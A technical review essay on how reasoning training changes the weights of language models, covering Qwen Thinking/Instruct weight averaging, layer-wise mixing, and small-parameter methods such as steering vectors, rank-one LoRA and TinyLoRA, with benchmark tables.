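The starting model already scored 94.0% on GSM8K and DPO kept it at about that level, so DPO's tiny change probably didn't teach it long reasoning. SFT lowered the score to 87.6%. SFT may have replaced the model's longer working with the teacher's shorter style, while DPO mostly left the longer working in place. Either way, a large delta here went with less written reasoning, so the size of a delta doesn't show whether the model has shifted toward longer or shorter reasoning.

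The method also affects where the network changes. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT, using similar settings. Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, but SFT changed the weights more overall and had a greater effect on the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. They suspected that these changes were why SFT lowered scores on knowledge tests. To test this, they froze parts of the model, but scores rose on one knowledge test and fell on others, so the experiment was inconclusive.

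### Dense changes without long reasoning

Altaf's fine-tuning runs complete the comparison by showing dense changes in models that had not learned to think at length. He trained two small base models on short instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code and Wikipedia text with the words in random order. With 32-bit storage, every run changed practically every weight. Training on the scrambled text produced changes just as dense as training on the instructions, although the models could learn almost nothing from it beyond how often each word occurs.

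The data had a clearer effect on the direction of the changes. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions in each matrix, using a score that is 1 for identical sets and 0.02–0.04 for random ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, two runs scored 0.26–0.32 when trained on the same kind of data and 0.20–0.22 when trained on different kinds.

A change with the same density and size as real training can have the opposite effect. Altaf added random noise to each attention and feed-forward matrix in Qwen3-0.6B-Base, equal in size to the change that Qwen's own post-training had made there. The model's score on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas Qwen's post-training produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%.

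The dense weight difference that Lan and colleagues found between the Qwen Thinking and Instruct models is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning before answering requires widespread changes. SFT at ordinary learning rates would change nearly all the weights whatever the examples contained, and Qwen relied heavily on imitation for its earlier models. Density roughly indicates how far the weights have moved relative to the precision at which they are stored, and that distance depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Teaching long reasoning could still increase density indirectly if developers train for more steps to do it.

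## What happens when the two models' weights are averaged

Lan and colleagues feared a "high-loss ridge" between the Thinking and Instruct models, where mixtures of the two would perform worse than either model alone. They averaged the models' weights and found that the mixtures worked.

### Why a shared ancestor helps

Mode connectivity in general allows a curved path between two models. Averaging needs the stricter, linear kind, which Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, write as

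loss(λA + (1 − λ)B) ≤ max(loss(A), loss(B)) + ε

for every λ between 0 and 1, with a small ε. No mixture may be noticeably worse than the worse parent.

Averaging the weights of two good models can easily produce a bad one. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights and should turn 1 into 1.2. The weights (1.2, 1) and (−1.2, −1) both do this, but their average is (0, 0), which turns every input into 0. Large networks have the same problem. Shuffling the middle entries of a feed-forward part leaves its output unchanged, but averaging a model with its shuffled copy mixes the weights of unrelated entries.

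Models trained from one checkpoint start with the same signs and the same order of entries, and later training usually moves the weights too little to rearrange them.

The smaller Qwen pair seems to have a recent common ancestor. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, compared versions of Qwen3-4B with a score that is lower for more similar weights:

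| | Instruct-2507 | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-4B (the earlier model with both modes) | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| Instruct-2507 | – | 0.027 |

The two models are less than half as far from each other as either is from the released base. If the score behaves like an ordinary distance, their changes from the base have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The simplest explanation is that they shared a long stretch of training, which Qwen has not described, and split late. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the Thinking model may descend from Qwen3-4B, because 0.0633 is slightly less than 0.0638, but that difference is too small to show anything.

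### No collapse between the Qwen models

Lan and colleagues tried seven established merging methods on both Qwen pairs. The simplest was a weighted average. SLERP follows an arc instead of a straight line to preserve the length of the weights. The others (DARE, TIES, EMR, LORE and TWIN) prune, compress or reconcile the two models' changes before combining them. They tested the merged models on AIME 2024 and 2025, the harder HMMT 2025 contest, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and creative writing.

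None of the weighted averages or SLERP mixtures collapsed, and most methods gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and length. As the Thinking model's share of the mixture (λ) increased, accuracy and token use changed slowly at first, then rose steeply at about 0.6 to 0.7. Some mixtures were more accurate than the Thinking model and used fewer tokens, including the smaller pair's at λ = 0.8 and the larger pair's at 0.7.

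Wu and colleagues averaged the same pairs and published more detailed figures, shown here for the smaller pair. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions on things like format and length. The marker is the one that closes a Thinking model's reasoning.

| Thinking weight | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens | AIME 2025 answers with marker | GPQA tokens | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
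| 0 | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0% | 570 | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 16,794 | 0% | 1,107 | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 12,448 | 1.4% | 5,634 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11,189 | 59.6% | 7,548 | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 12,681 | 100% | 8,769 | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% | 8,427 | 86.9% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 22,813 | 99.9% | 9,114 | 86.6% |

At a mixing weight of 0.8, the averaged model matches the Thinking model on AIME with 23% fewer tokens. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 60:40 mixture of Qwen3-4B models on mathematics problems chosen because their answer lengths vary widely. The mixture scored 20.0% using 12,092 tokens per answer, while the thinking model scored 22.0% using 27,238. The direct model used almost as many tokens as the mixture but scored only 13.5%.

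IFEval scores do dip between the two models. Both parents score above 83%, but the even mixture scores 69%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to longer outputs, since some of the instructions limit length. The missing marker probably matters too, because without it the checker would treat the model's deliberation as part of its answer. Lan and colleagues saw a similar decline in creative writing and traced it mainly to mixed formats and stray tags; human readers found no loss of writing quality. So the path between the two models is connected for reasoning, though formatting gets somewhat worse along the way.

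Connectivity also depends on which two models are merged. Yang, Qian and colleagues report in *ReasonAny* that merging reasoning models with specialists in other domains often destroys performance. This fits poorly with the idea that differences in knowledge are easy to average and differences in strategy are hard.

A mixture's distance from the Thinking model doesn't by itself predict how well it works. Wu and colleagues mixed the Thinking model with Qwen3-4B-Base at 80:20. By their similarity score, this mixture is about as far from the Thinking model as the even mixture with the Instruct model. But the mixture with the base closed its reasoning with the marker in every AIME answer and scored 67.7%, while the even mixture did so in 60% of answers and scored 62.5%.

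### Why replacing weights works when dropping them fails

Lan and colleagues also tried three arbitrary ways of merging. The crudest copies the k% of weights that differ most between the two models from the Thinking model into the Instruct model. This works about as well as the established methods. They also found that deleting a random half of the delta destroys the model. If that happens because the delta's parts depend on one another, it is hard to explain why copying only the weights that differ most works so well.

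Copying takes each weight from one parent or the other, so its thinking weight is either 0 or 1. Drop-and-rescale doubles the changes it keeps, so half of the weights have a thinking weight of 0 and the other half overshoot to 2.

Copying only the half of the weights that changed most also leaves out little of the total difference. If the changes follow a bell curve, that half accounts for about 93% of the sum of squared changes. Copying it brings the smaller Instruct model to within 2.1% of the Thinking model. Dropping a random half of the changes and doubling the rest leaves the model 7.9% away, as far as it was at the start.

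The effect of the noise seems to depend on where it falls as well as how much there is. Lan and colleagues merged models successfully after pruning each model's delta from Qwen3-4B at a 20% drop rate. By Wu and colleagues' score, those deltas are more than twice as large as the delta between the two models. At a thinking weight of 0.8, the resulting noise would be about 7.6% of the model's length, almost as much as in the test that destroyed the model. This estimate is rough because the score is not the L2 distance.

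A cleaner test would take each weight at random from one parent or the other, without rescaling. The resulting model would equal the even average plus noise half as long as the delta. If this model collapsed while the even average worked, that would be better evidence that particular changes have to be present together.

### A sharp threshold from a smooth change

To examine the steep rise more closely, Lan and colleagues tested thinking weights from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01, with 20 runs each. The rise came at higher thinking weights on harder tests. For the larger pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63, and on AIME 2025 between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT 2025, accuracy only began to improve significantly around 0.69. They take this to mean that complex reasoning needs a "critical threshold of parameter adjustments".

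A threshold in behaviour doesn't require one in the weights. Suppose a model stops with probability p after each step of its reasoning, so that it writes 1/p steps on average. If averaging lowers p evenly from 100% in the direct model to 1% in the thinking model, the even mixture writes about 2 steps, the mixture at 0.9 writes about 9, and the thinking model writes 100. The stopping probability falls at a constant rate, and nearly all the extra length comes at the end. (Real answers also end when the problem is solved, so their length levels off.)

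Accuracy can behave the same way. If a solution needs n correct steps and each is right with probability q, the model succeeds with probability qⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 20-step problem | 100-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

Steady improvement in each step therefore produces a later rise on longer problems, as in Lan and colleagues' results.

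A steady underlying change can produce a sudden jump in the share of answers with the marker. On IFEval, that share rose from 1.6% to 69.9% to 99.6% as the thinking model's weight in the average went from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6. The log-odds, log(share / (1 − share)), were −4.1, 0.8 and 5.5, so they rose by 5.0 and then by 4.7. A score that rises in a nearly straight line would produce this jump. Three points averaged over many prompts can't prove that this is the cause, but they give no reason to look for an abrupt change in the weights.

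The marker that closes the reasoning is also a poor guide to when thinking starts. GPQA answers became five times as long between 0.2 and 0.4, but only 4% of them contained the marker. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the mixture at 0.4 had to choose one of three phrases. It reasoned for a long paragraph, as the Thinking model did, but then wrote a marker meant for tool calls instead of the closing marker. Counting closing markers would misclassify this response as a direct answer.

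In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) report no switch, and describe a smooth, monotonic trade-off between accuracy and length for the smaller Qwen pair. They also recorded the model's internal vectors at the thinking marker on 50 problems, and the main direction of variation closely followed the thinking weight, with a correlation of 0.974. But their results include a switch in the output. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the share of answers with explicit thinking was 0% at a thinking weight of 0.3, 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.5, the share was 83% on the easy GSM8K and about 50% on AIME. This pair seems to show both smooth internal change and an abrupt change in behaviour, which are compatible.

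The second pair of models gave less regular results. An even mixture of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek's distilled 7B model wrote 15,330 tokens per AIME 2024 answer, over four times as many as the mixture at 0.3, but scored 20.0% against that mixture's 23.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the drop in accuracy may be chance, but the longer answers did not raise the score.

*DART* (2025) and *MI-Distillation* (2026) average two models' weights in different proportions to produce reasoning texts of intermediate length, which are then used to train other models. *MI-Distillation* compared these texts numerically and found that models with neighbouring proportions wrote the most similar texts, with the style shifting gradually from one parent model's to the other's. *DART* averages only models from the same pretrained checkpoint.

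### Mixtures as earlier checkpoints

Lan and colleagues suggest that a mixture resembles a checkpoint from partway through training a direct model into a thinking one. If so, the best mixtures would beat the Thinking model because the last part of its training made its outputs longer but not more accurate. This explanation holds only if training moves the weights in a fairly straight line.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes weights in close to a straight line. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a line to each weight's path during training and measured R², the share of the weight's variation that the line explains. R² was around 0.8 for RLVR, with over 70% of weights above 0.7, and around 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning. A weight that wanders at random would average about 0.44, so by this measure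 only RLVR moves weights in a clear direction. The probabilities of individual tokens also changed steadily, with "wait" and "but" becoming more likely.

Wang and colleagues then extended the line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 to predict later weights without further training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until the predicted step 900, then fell as errors in the estimated direction grew.

They trace the straightness to noisy rewards. RLVR rewards every token in an attempt that reaches a correct final answer, including the mistakes, so fine details tend to cancel out and the most common successful patterns remain. When they added noise to SFT, its median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. Changing the optimiser or raising the learning rate tenfold barely changed how straight the RLVR paths were.

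For RLVR, a point on the line between the two models' weights probably resembles a real checkpoint. The main run started from a model that already reasoned at length, but one run from Qwen3-8B-Base was also mostly linear. The Qwen pairs are a weaker case for the hypothesis, because Qwen didn't produce one model by training the other, and their training probably included a lot of SFT.

Some training changes even help a model that never went through that training. Zbeeb and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, and subtracted the first from the second. They called the result a reasoning vector and added it to Qwen2.5-Instruct:

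| Version with 1.5 billion weights | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Original | 45.1% |
| Vector added | 47.7% |
| Vector added, with the prompt "Think step by step" | 50.0% |
| Vector subtracted | 33.4% |

Each score comes from a single run, and the paper doesn't report the original model's score with the same prompt, so the prompt may account for part of the gain to 50.0%. A comparison with a random vector of the same length is essential for interpreting the fall after subtraction, because Altaf's random noise damaged a model far more. The vector covers the whole network and improves short worked solutions to school problems, so it provides little evidence about where long reasoning sits.

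### Mixing parts of the network separately

Plain averaging can't test whether reasoning is local, because every mixture moves all the weights at once. Yang and colleagues nevertheless reach the opposite conclusion to Lan and colleagues about the same two models. They found that the models' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer and differ most in the middle and later layers. From this they infer "targeted modifications" instead of global shifts. The measurements are largely consistent, since a relative distance of 7.9% corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.997, and weights can change slightly in every layer while changing most in some.

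Wu and colleagues came closer to a test by mixing only some of the 36 layers, at a thinking weight of 0.8, and leaving the others as they were in the Instruct model:

| Layers mixed | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens | Answers with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0% |
| First third | 42.5% | 32,151 | 0% |
| Middle third | 54.7% | 20,679 | 10.6% |
| Last third | 51.4% | 14,987 | 31.2% |
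| First and middle | 59.1% | 18,044 | 48.1% |
| Middle and last | 69.5% | 13,159 | 100% |
| All | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% |

The middle third alone produces the marker in 11% of answers, the last third alone in 31%, and the two together in all of them. This is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems, because adding their separate effects in log-odds predicts almost the same result. The Instruct model produced no marker in 1,920 answers, so its log-odds are probably around −7.6 or lower. The middle third raises them to −2.1 and the last third to −0.8. Adding both increases to the Instruct model's log-odds gives at least 4.6, or a share of 99%, without any interaction between the thirds.

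Accuracy is better evidence for coordination. Mixing only the first third of the layers lowers accuracy by 4 points and doubles the length of the answers, but adding the first third to the other two raises accuracy by 11 points. A change of scale can't explain this reversal from loss to gain. The early layers' changes apparently help only when the later layers have changed to match, which is the kind of dependence that Lan and colleagues proposed. But ordinary instruction training also makes late layers depend on early ones, so this may not be specific to reasoning.

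The type of matrix matters as well. When Wu and colleagues mixed only the attention parts, the marker appeared in just 0.7% of answers. When they mixed only the feed-forward parts, it still appeared in 99.9%, though accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5%. *GRIP* (So, Wu and Lin, 2026) found a similar asymmetry on five tests by varying the thinking weight from 0 to 1 in one type of part and holding everything else at 0.5. Changing the feed-forward parts raised average accuracy from 61% to 78% and increased length by 178%. Changing the attention parts kept accuracy between 69% and 72% and increased length by only 26%. Feed-forward parts hold most of the weights, so some of this difference may come from the number of weights changed.

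GRIP learns 74 separate thinking weights, one for each attention and feed-forward part and two for the remaining weights. All start at 0.8, and reinforcement learning then adjusts only these numbers, with higher rewards for short correct answers. The resulting model averaged 76.5% with 7,930 tokens, against 76.0% with 10,856 for the Thinking model. A uniform SLERP mixture also scored 76.5%, so the advantage of separate weights is shorter answers.

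The learned values differed widely between layers. Early layers stayed close to the Thinking model, while the values for the middle feed-forward parts averaged about 0.55. GRIP learns very few values, but each one scales a change that Qwen's training had already found by adjusting billions of weights. The result therefore shows that an existing thinking model needs little adjustment to become more concise, but it doesn't show how few values would be enough to teach a direct model to think.

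The absence of a ridge between the two models weakens the argument from distance, because a gap of 7.9% evidently doesn't put them in separate regions. It also makes it less likely that the changes depend on each other as strongly as in the two-weight network, where the straight line from (1, 1) to (−1.2, −1) passes through an output of 0. Dependence that strong would tend to produce a ridge between the Qwen models too. Milder dependence, like that between the early and later layers, can exist without producing one.

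These results don't settle whether learning to reason requires changes across the whole network. When only the last 24 layers were mixed, the model produced the marker every time and achieved about two thirds of the accuracy gain, but those layers came from a model whose training could change all 36. Training restricted to a few layers from the start might find a different solution.

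## How small a change can make a model reason at length

Researchers have tested whether learning to reason at length requires changes across the whole network by letting training adjust fewer and fewer parameters. A result is evidence against that requirement only if the model did not reason at length before training and does so afterward. Most of the experiments meet only part of this condition.

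### No change at all

Many current models, like Qwen3-32B, can switch between answering directly and thinking first without any change to their weights. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five of them on 100 moral dilemmas, changing only a setting in the request. In thinking mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question, and Qwen3.5-397B averaged 2,639. The setting doesn't always turn thinking off completely. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, still reasons minimally at its lowest setting.

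In models with published weights, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, the reasoning setting changes the template around the user's message. The reply starts with a marker that either opens or closes the reasoning, and the model continues from there.

A direct model and a thinking model can therefore have the same weights. But developers trained these models for both modes, presumably with all the weights free to change, and the setting only selects between the modes. Being able to switch easily doesn't show how much the weights had to change for the model to learn to think at length. To find that out, researchers need to start from a model that doesn't yet do so.

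### One vector in one layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the weights of four models and used reinforcement learning to train one extra vector per layer. The program adds this steering vector to the layer's output at every token, whatever the text. These are the GSM8K scores after training on GSM8K:

| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | All weights trained |
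|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

The first two models could already do much of the arithmetic they seem to have learned from nothing. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured 55.7% for the same untrained Qwen model and 39.7% for the Llama model. They used prompts that suit base models and always took the most probable token. Sinii and colleagues instead sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities and counted an answer only if the model put it in a box. More than half of the gain in those two rows probably comes from presenting answers correctly and sampling less erratically.

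Sinii and colleagues assume that a steering vector can only amplify features that a network already has. If so, the results show that the base models already had the skills. The assumption is plausible but not certain, because later layers process the added vector nonlinearly. Where the vectors performed worse than full training, LoRA usually made up much of the difference.

A follow-up makes a sharper test of whether the change has to reach every layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained a vector in only one layer at a time. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector has 3,584 numbers, compared with more than seven billion weights in the model. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests:

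| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, tokens sampled at random | 14.3% |
| Untrained, always the most probable token | 24.8% |
| Vector in the last layer | 29.4% |
| Vector in the best single layer | 40.1% |
| Vectors in all 28 layers | 42.9% |
| All weights trained | 43.8% |

All the trained versions used random sampling. The best single vector achieved 87% of the gain from training all the weights, and vectors in 25 of the 28 layers scored between 35% and 40%. Training could therefore produce this gain without changing the whole network or relying on one particular layer.

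Much of the gain has little to do with long reasoning, though. The untrained model gets about a third of that gain if it always chooses the most probable token. The last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added that word to the prompt, the untrained model's score rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector.

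The vector in the next-to-last layer also made the model favour words like "calculations" over "solution", which the researchers think may make it less likely to end too soon. But none of these effects amounts to checking an answer and starting again.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also a poor model for studying longer reasoning. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only one whose answers did not become notably longer. The steering experiments used different training problems, so the same may not hold there. Still, a single vector may have matched most of the effect of full training because full training did not teach this model to write longer answers.

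### One direction per matrix

A better test is to take a model that answers directly and train it on examples of long reasoning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning texts written by DeepSeek-R1. It applied rank-one LoRA to all seven attention and feed-forward matrices in each of the 64 layers. The trained LoRA parameters amount to less than 0.03% of the model's parameter count.

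| Test | Untrained | Rank-one LoRA | All weights trained | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30, so the rank-one model and the fully trained one differ by only three problems.

Ward and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that a small change can turn a direct model into a thinking one, because their model learned from R1's long deliberations. They compared scores rather than the lengths of answers, but some parts of the trained change responded specifically to words like "Wait" and "Hmm". It is unclear whether those parts also cause the model to reconsider. When the researchers steered the model with them, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to get a noticeable effect,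 though the model did tend to backtrack at that strength.

The change had low rank and few degrees of freedom, but it applied to all 448 matrices and could alter nearly every entry in them. When Ward and colleagues removed the attention changes, the model did worse but still beat the untrained model. When they removed the feed-forward changes instead, it did badly on all three tests and fell below the untrained model on one. The feed-forward changes contained about three quarters of the trained parameters, which may explain part of the difference.

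The attention changes evidently need the feed-forward changes to be useful, so even a very small edit can involve some coordination between the two. Ward and colleagues found that removing the changes in layers 44 to 46 or layer 62 affected the model's outputs most. They did not train a model in which only those layers could change, so the experiment can't show whether changing only a few layers would have been enough.

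LoRA also works with reinforcement learning, but many of those experiments start from a model that already thinks at length. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way. It went from solving 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems to solving 13, as many as the best model they tested that had all its weights trained from the same starting point. They suggest that LoRA quickly adapts the format of the reasoning and leaves the model's knowledge largely intact. That would explain how a small change can improve a model that already thinks at length, but the experiment doesn't test how a model that answers directly learns to do so.

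### Thirteen numbers

Rank-one LoRA still trains millions of numbers in a large model. TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues used to train only 13, changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, keeping only its two largest components. The P matrices are 2 by 2 and contain fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only the multipliers v₁ to vᵤ, which several weight matrices can share. The change depends only on the two strongest input directions of W and affects only its two strongest output directions, and the multipliers determine how these directions are mixed.

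Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, or 196 in total. If up to 16 matrices share one multiplier, 13 multipliers cover the whole model and take up 26 bytes in bf16.

Morris and colleagues trained this model on GSM8K with both reinforcement learning and SFT:

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

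Training even a single parameter with reinforcement learning raised the score by about four points. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained parameters, and Ward and colleagues' rank-one LoRA had well over that.

Morris and colleagues explain the gap by how much information the model has to absorb in each kind of training. In SFT, every token of an example counts equally, so the model has to learn the example's wording along with its method. In reinforcement learning, only the reward contains useful information. If an answer is marked only right or wrong, the reward gives at most one bit per attempt, and less when the outcome is predictable (0.47 bits at a 90% success rate). Features of the text that are unrelated to success also tend to average out over many attempts.

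The argument explains why SFT needs more capacity, but not why 13 numbers are enough for reinforcement learning. The GSM8K run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, so the rewards could have contained up to 90,000 bits, while 13 bf16 numbers hold only 208. The useful change must have been simple for some other reason, most likely because the model could already solve the problems.

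The SFT comparison is also somewhat unfair because the reference answers differ in style from the model's own. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on unfamiliar text.

On six mathematics tests, including harder ones such as AIME, Morris and colleagues report an average of 40.3% for the untrained model, 50.1% after training 13 numbers, 53.2% after training 196 and 55.2% after training all the weights. These averages suggest that training 13 numbers gives two thirds of the full gain, but they probably come from two models. Morris and colleagues took the 40.3% and 55.2% figures from Zeng and colleagues, who measured them on the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, but the TinyLoRA paper attributes them to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the TinyLoRA runs started from the Instruct model, the right baseline is that model's score before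 the runs, and part of the apparent gain comes from Qwen's earlier training.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) later found much smaller effects on the Instruct model, as part of 2,098 training runs on ten models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained almost nothing from training up to four numbers, and even ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points on MATH-500. Their setup differed from the earlier one in that they shared every multiplier across the whole network and limited answers to 1,024 tokens.

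The Qwen base model had more to gain. Reinforcement learning raised its MATH-500 score by 6.9 points with four numbers, 16.9 with 256 and 28.5 with the 81 million numbers of an ordinary LoRA. But those scores come from random sampling, which can greatly exaggerate what a model learned. On GSM8K, training 256 numbers had this effect:

| Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Untrained | 256 numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
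| Tokens sampled at random | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| Always the most probable token | 88.0% | 88.2% |

The training mostly raised the probability of tokens the model was already likely to sample. Scores can also rise simply because a model stops repeating itself in a loop, which partly explains why training two numbers added 27.3 points to the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

Kulkarni and colleagues also showed that a search can easily miss a good small edit. They adjusted the same two numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which tries different settings and uses their scores to choose which to try next. This raised the Qwen base model's MATH-500 score by 7.1 points, compared with 2.2 for reinforcement learning.

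### Did the small edits teach long reasoning?

The TinyLoRA runs could not have produced reasoning as long as current thinking models do. Morris and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens on GSM8K and 3,072 in the runs on harder problems, whereas Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 averages over 22,000 tokens on AIME 2025. Within those limits, models with more trainable parameters tended to write longer answers. Training a few parameters may therefore be enough to get most of the accuracy but not most of the length.

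The number of parameters that must be trained also depends on the starting model. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Kulkarni and colleagues found that training up to four parameters changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points.

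Zeng and colleagues offer another reason why Qwen might need so little training. They had GPT-4o look for checking, backtracking and similar behaviours in the answers of their ten base models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these behaviours before reinforcement learning began, and training hardly changed how often they appeared. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost nothing to around 50% of answers. Checking and trying out cases became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers also grew from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens.

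Most of the successful small edits therefore come from the model family that had the least to learn. Mistral-Small-24B would be a much better test. Researchers could train a vector in one of its layers, or a few hundred parameters, with a generous limit on response length, and count how often the model checks its work and starts again. If those behaviours increased as much as they did in Zeng and colleagues' full training, it would be hard to argue that long reasoning requires a change across the whole network.

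### Why a small push can go a long way

As in the example of averaged models, a model's reasoning can grow much longer when its chance of stopping falls. If the model continues with probability c at each possible stopping point, the expected number of continuations is

c + c² + c³ + … = c / (1 − c)

If c is 0.2, the model continues 0.25 times on average. If c is 0.9, it continues 9 times. With 300 tokens per continuation, the extra reasoning grows from 75 tokens to 2,700.

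The expected number of continuations equals the odds of continuing. Since a model's scores for tokens are on a logarithmic scale, raising the odds from 0.25 to 9 means adding log(9 / 0.25), or about 3.6, to the score for continuing. A single fixed vector in the last layer could raise the score by roughly that much.

On its own, such a push would produce a bad thinking model. If c were 0.9 everywhere, the model would stop at its first answer in 10% of cases and continue at least 20 times in 12%, whether the problem was 2 + 3 or a contest question.

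The result is much better if the model already responds differently to right and wrong answers. Suppose it continues after 2% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Adding 3.6 to the score for continuing raises these figures to about 42% and 96%. The model would then stop fairly soon after a correct answer and nearly always reconsider an incorrect one. Training would have added only a constant, because the model had already learned to tell right answers from wrong ones in pretraining. If it hadn't, training would have to build that ability, which a single constant could not do.

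Small changes can also make a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved by 13 to 30 percentage points, and they conclude that training did more than rerank answers the model could already give.

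Small gains at each step multiply over a long solution. If a solution requires 30 correct choices, raising the accuracy of each from 70% to 95% raises the success rate from about one in 44,000 to 21%. The ability would look new, even though the model's most likely choice at each step had not changed.

### Where training changes the text

If small pushes at a few points explain the gains, trained and untrained models should agree on most tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four pairs of models, each a Qwen base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. When both models in a pair read the same text, their most probable next tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. At nearly all of those positions, the trained model's choice was among the base model's top five, with an average rank of about two.

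Akgül and colleagues then generated text with the base model, substituting the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which they take as proof that these few tokens cause the whole gain. But the set-up nearly guarantees this result. If both models always choose their most probable token, substituting the trained model's token at every disagreement produces the trained model's own answer. The test therefore shows little beyond confirming that disagreements are rare.

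In a second, more informative version, the researchers used the trained model's token only where the base model was uncertain, without checking where the two models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. The combination matched the trained model in one pair of models, came close in another, and clearly improved on the base model in the other two.

The disagreements also occurred mostly where the base model was uncertain. Almost any small change would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that training targeted those positions. For example, adding 0.5 to a token's score can put it in first place only if the leading token was less than 1.65 times as probable as it was. Adding random noise to the base model's weights would show how much of the pattern is specific to reinforcement learning.

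Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team made a similar comparison in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), but sampled tokens at random, so that agreement was not guaranteed by the set-up. They used Qwen2.5-32B and two versions trained with different RLVR recipes, SimpleRL and the less restrictive DAPO. The probabilities for the next token were almost the same at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO. The team then let the base model write, and took tokens from the trained model only where the probabilities differed substantially:

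| Test and recipe | Tokens changed per answer | Share of the answer | Base model's score | Score with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |

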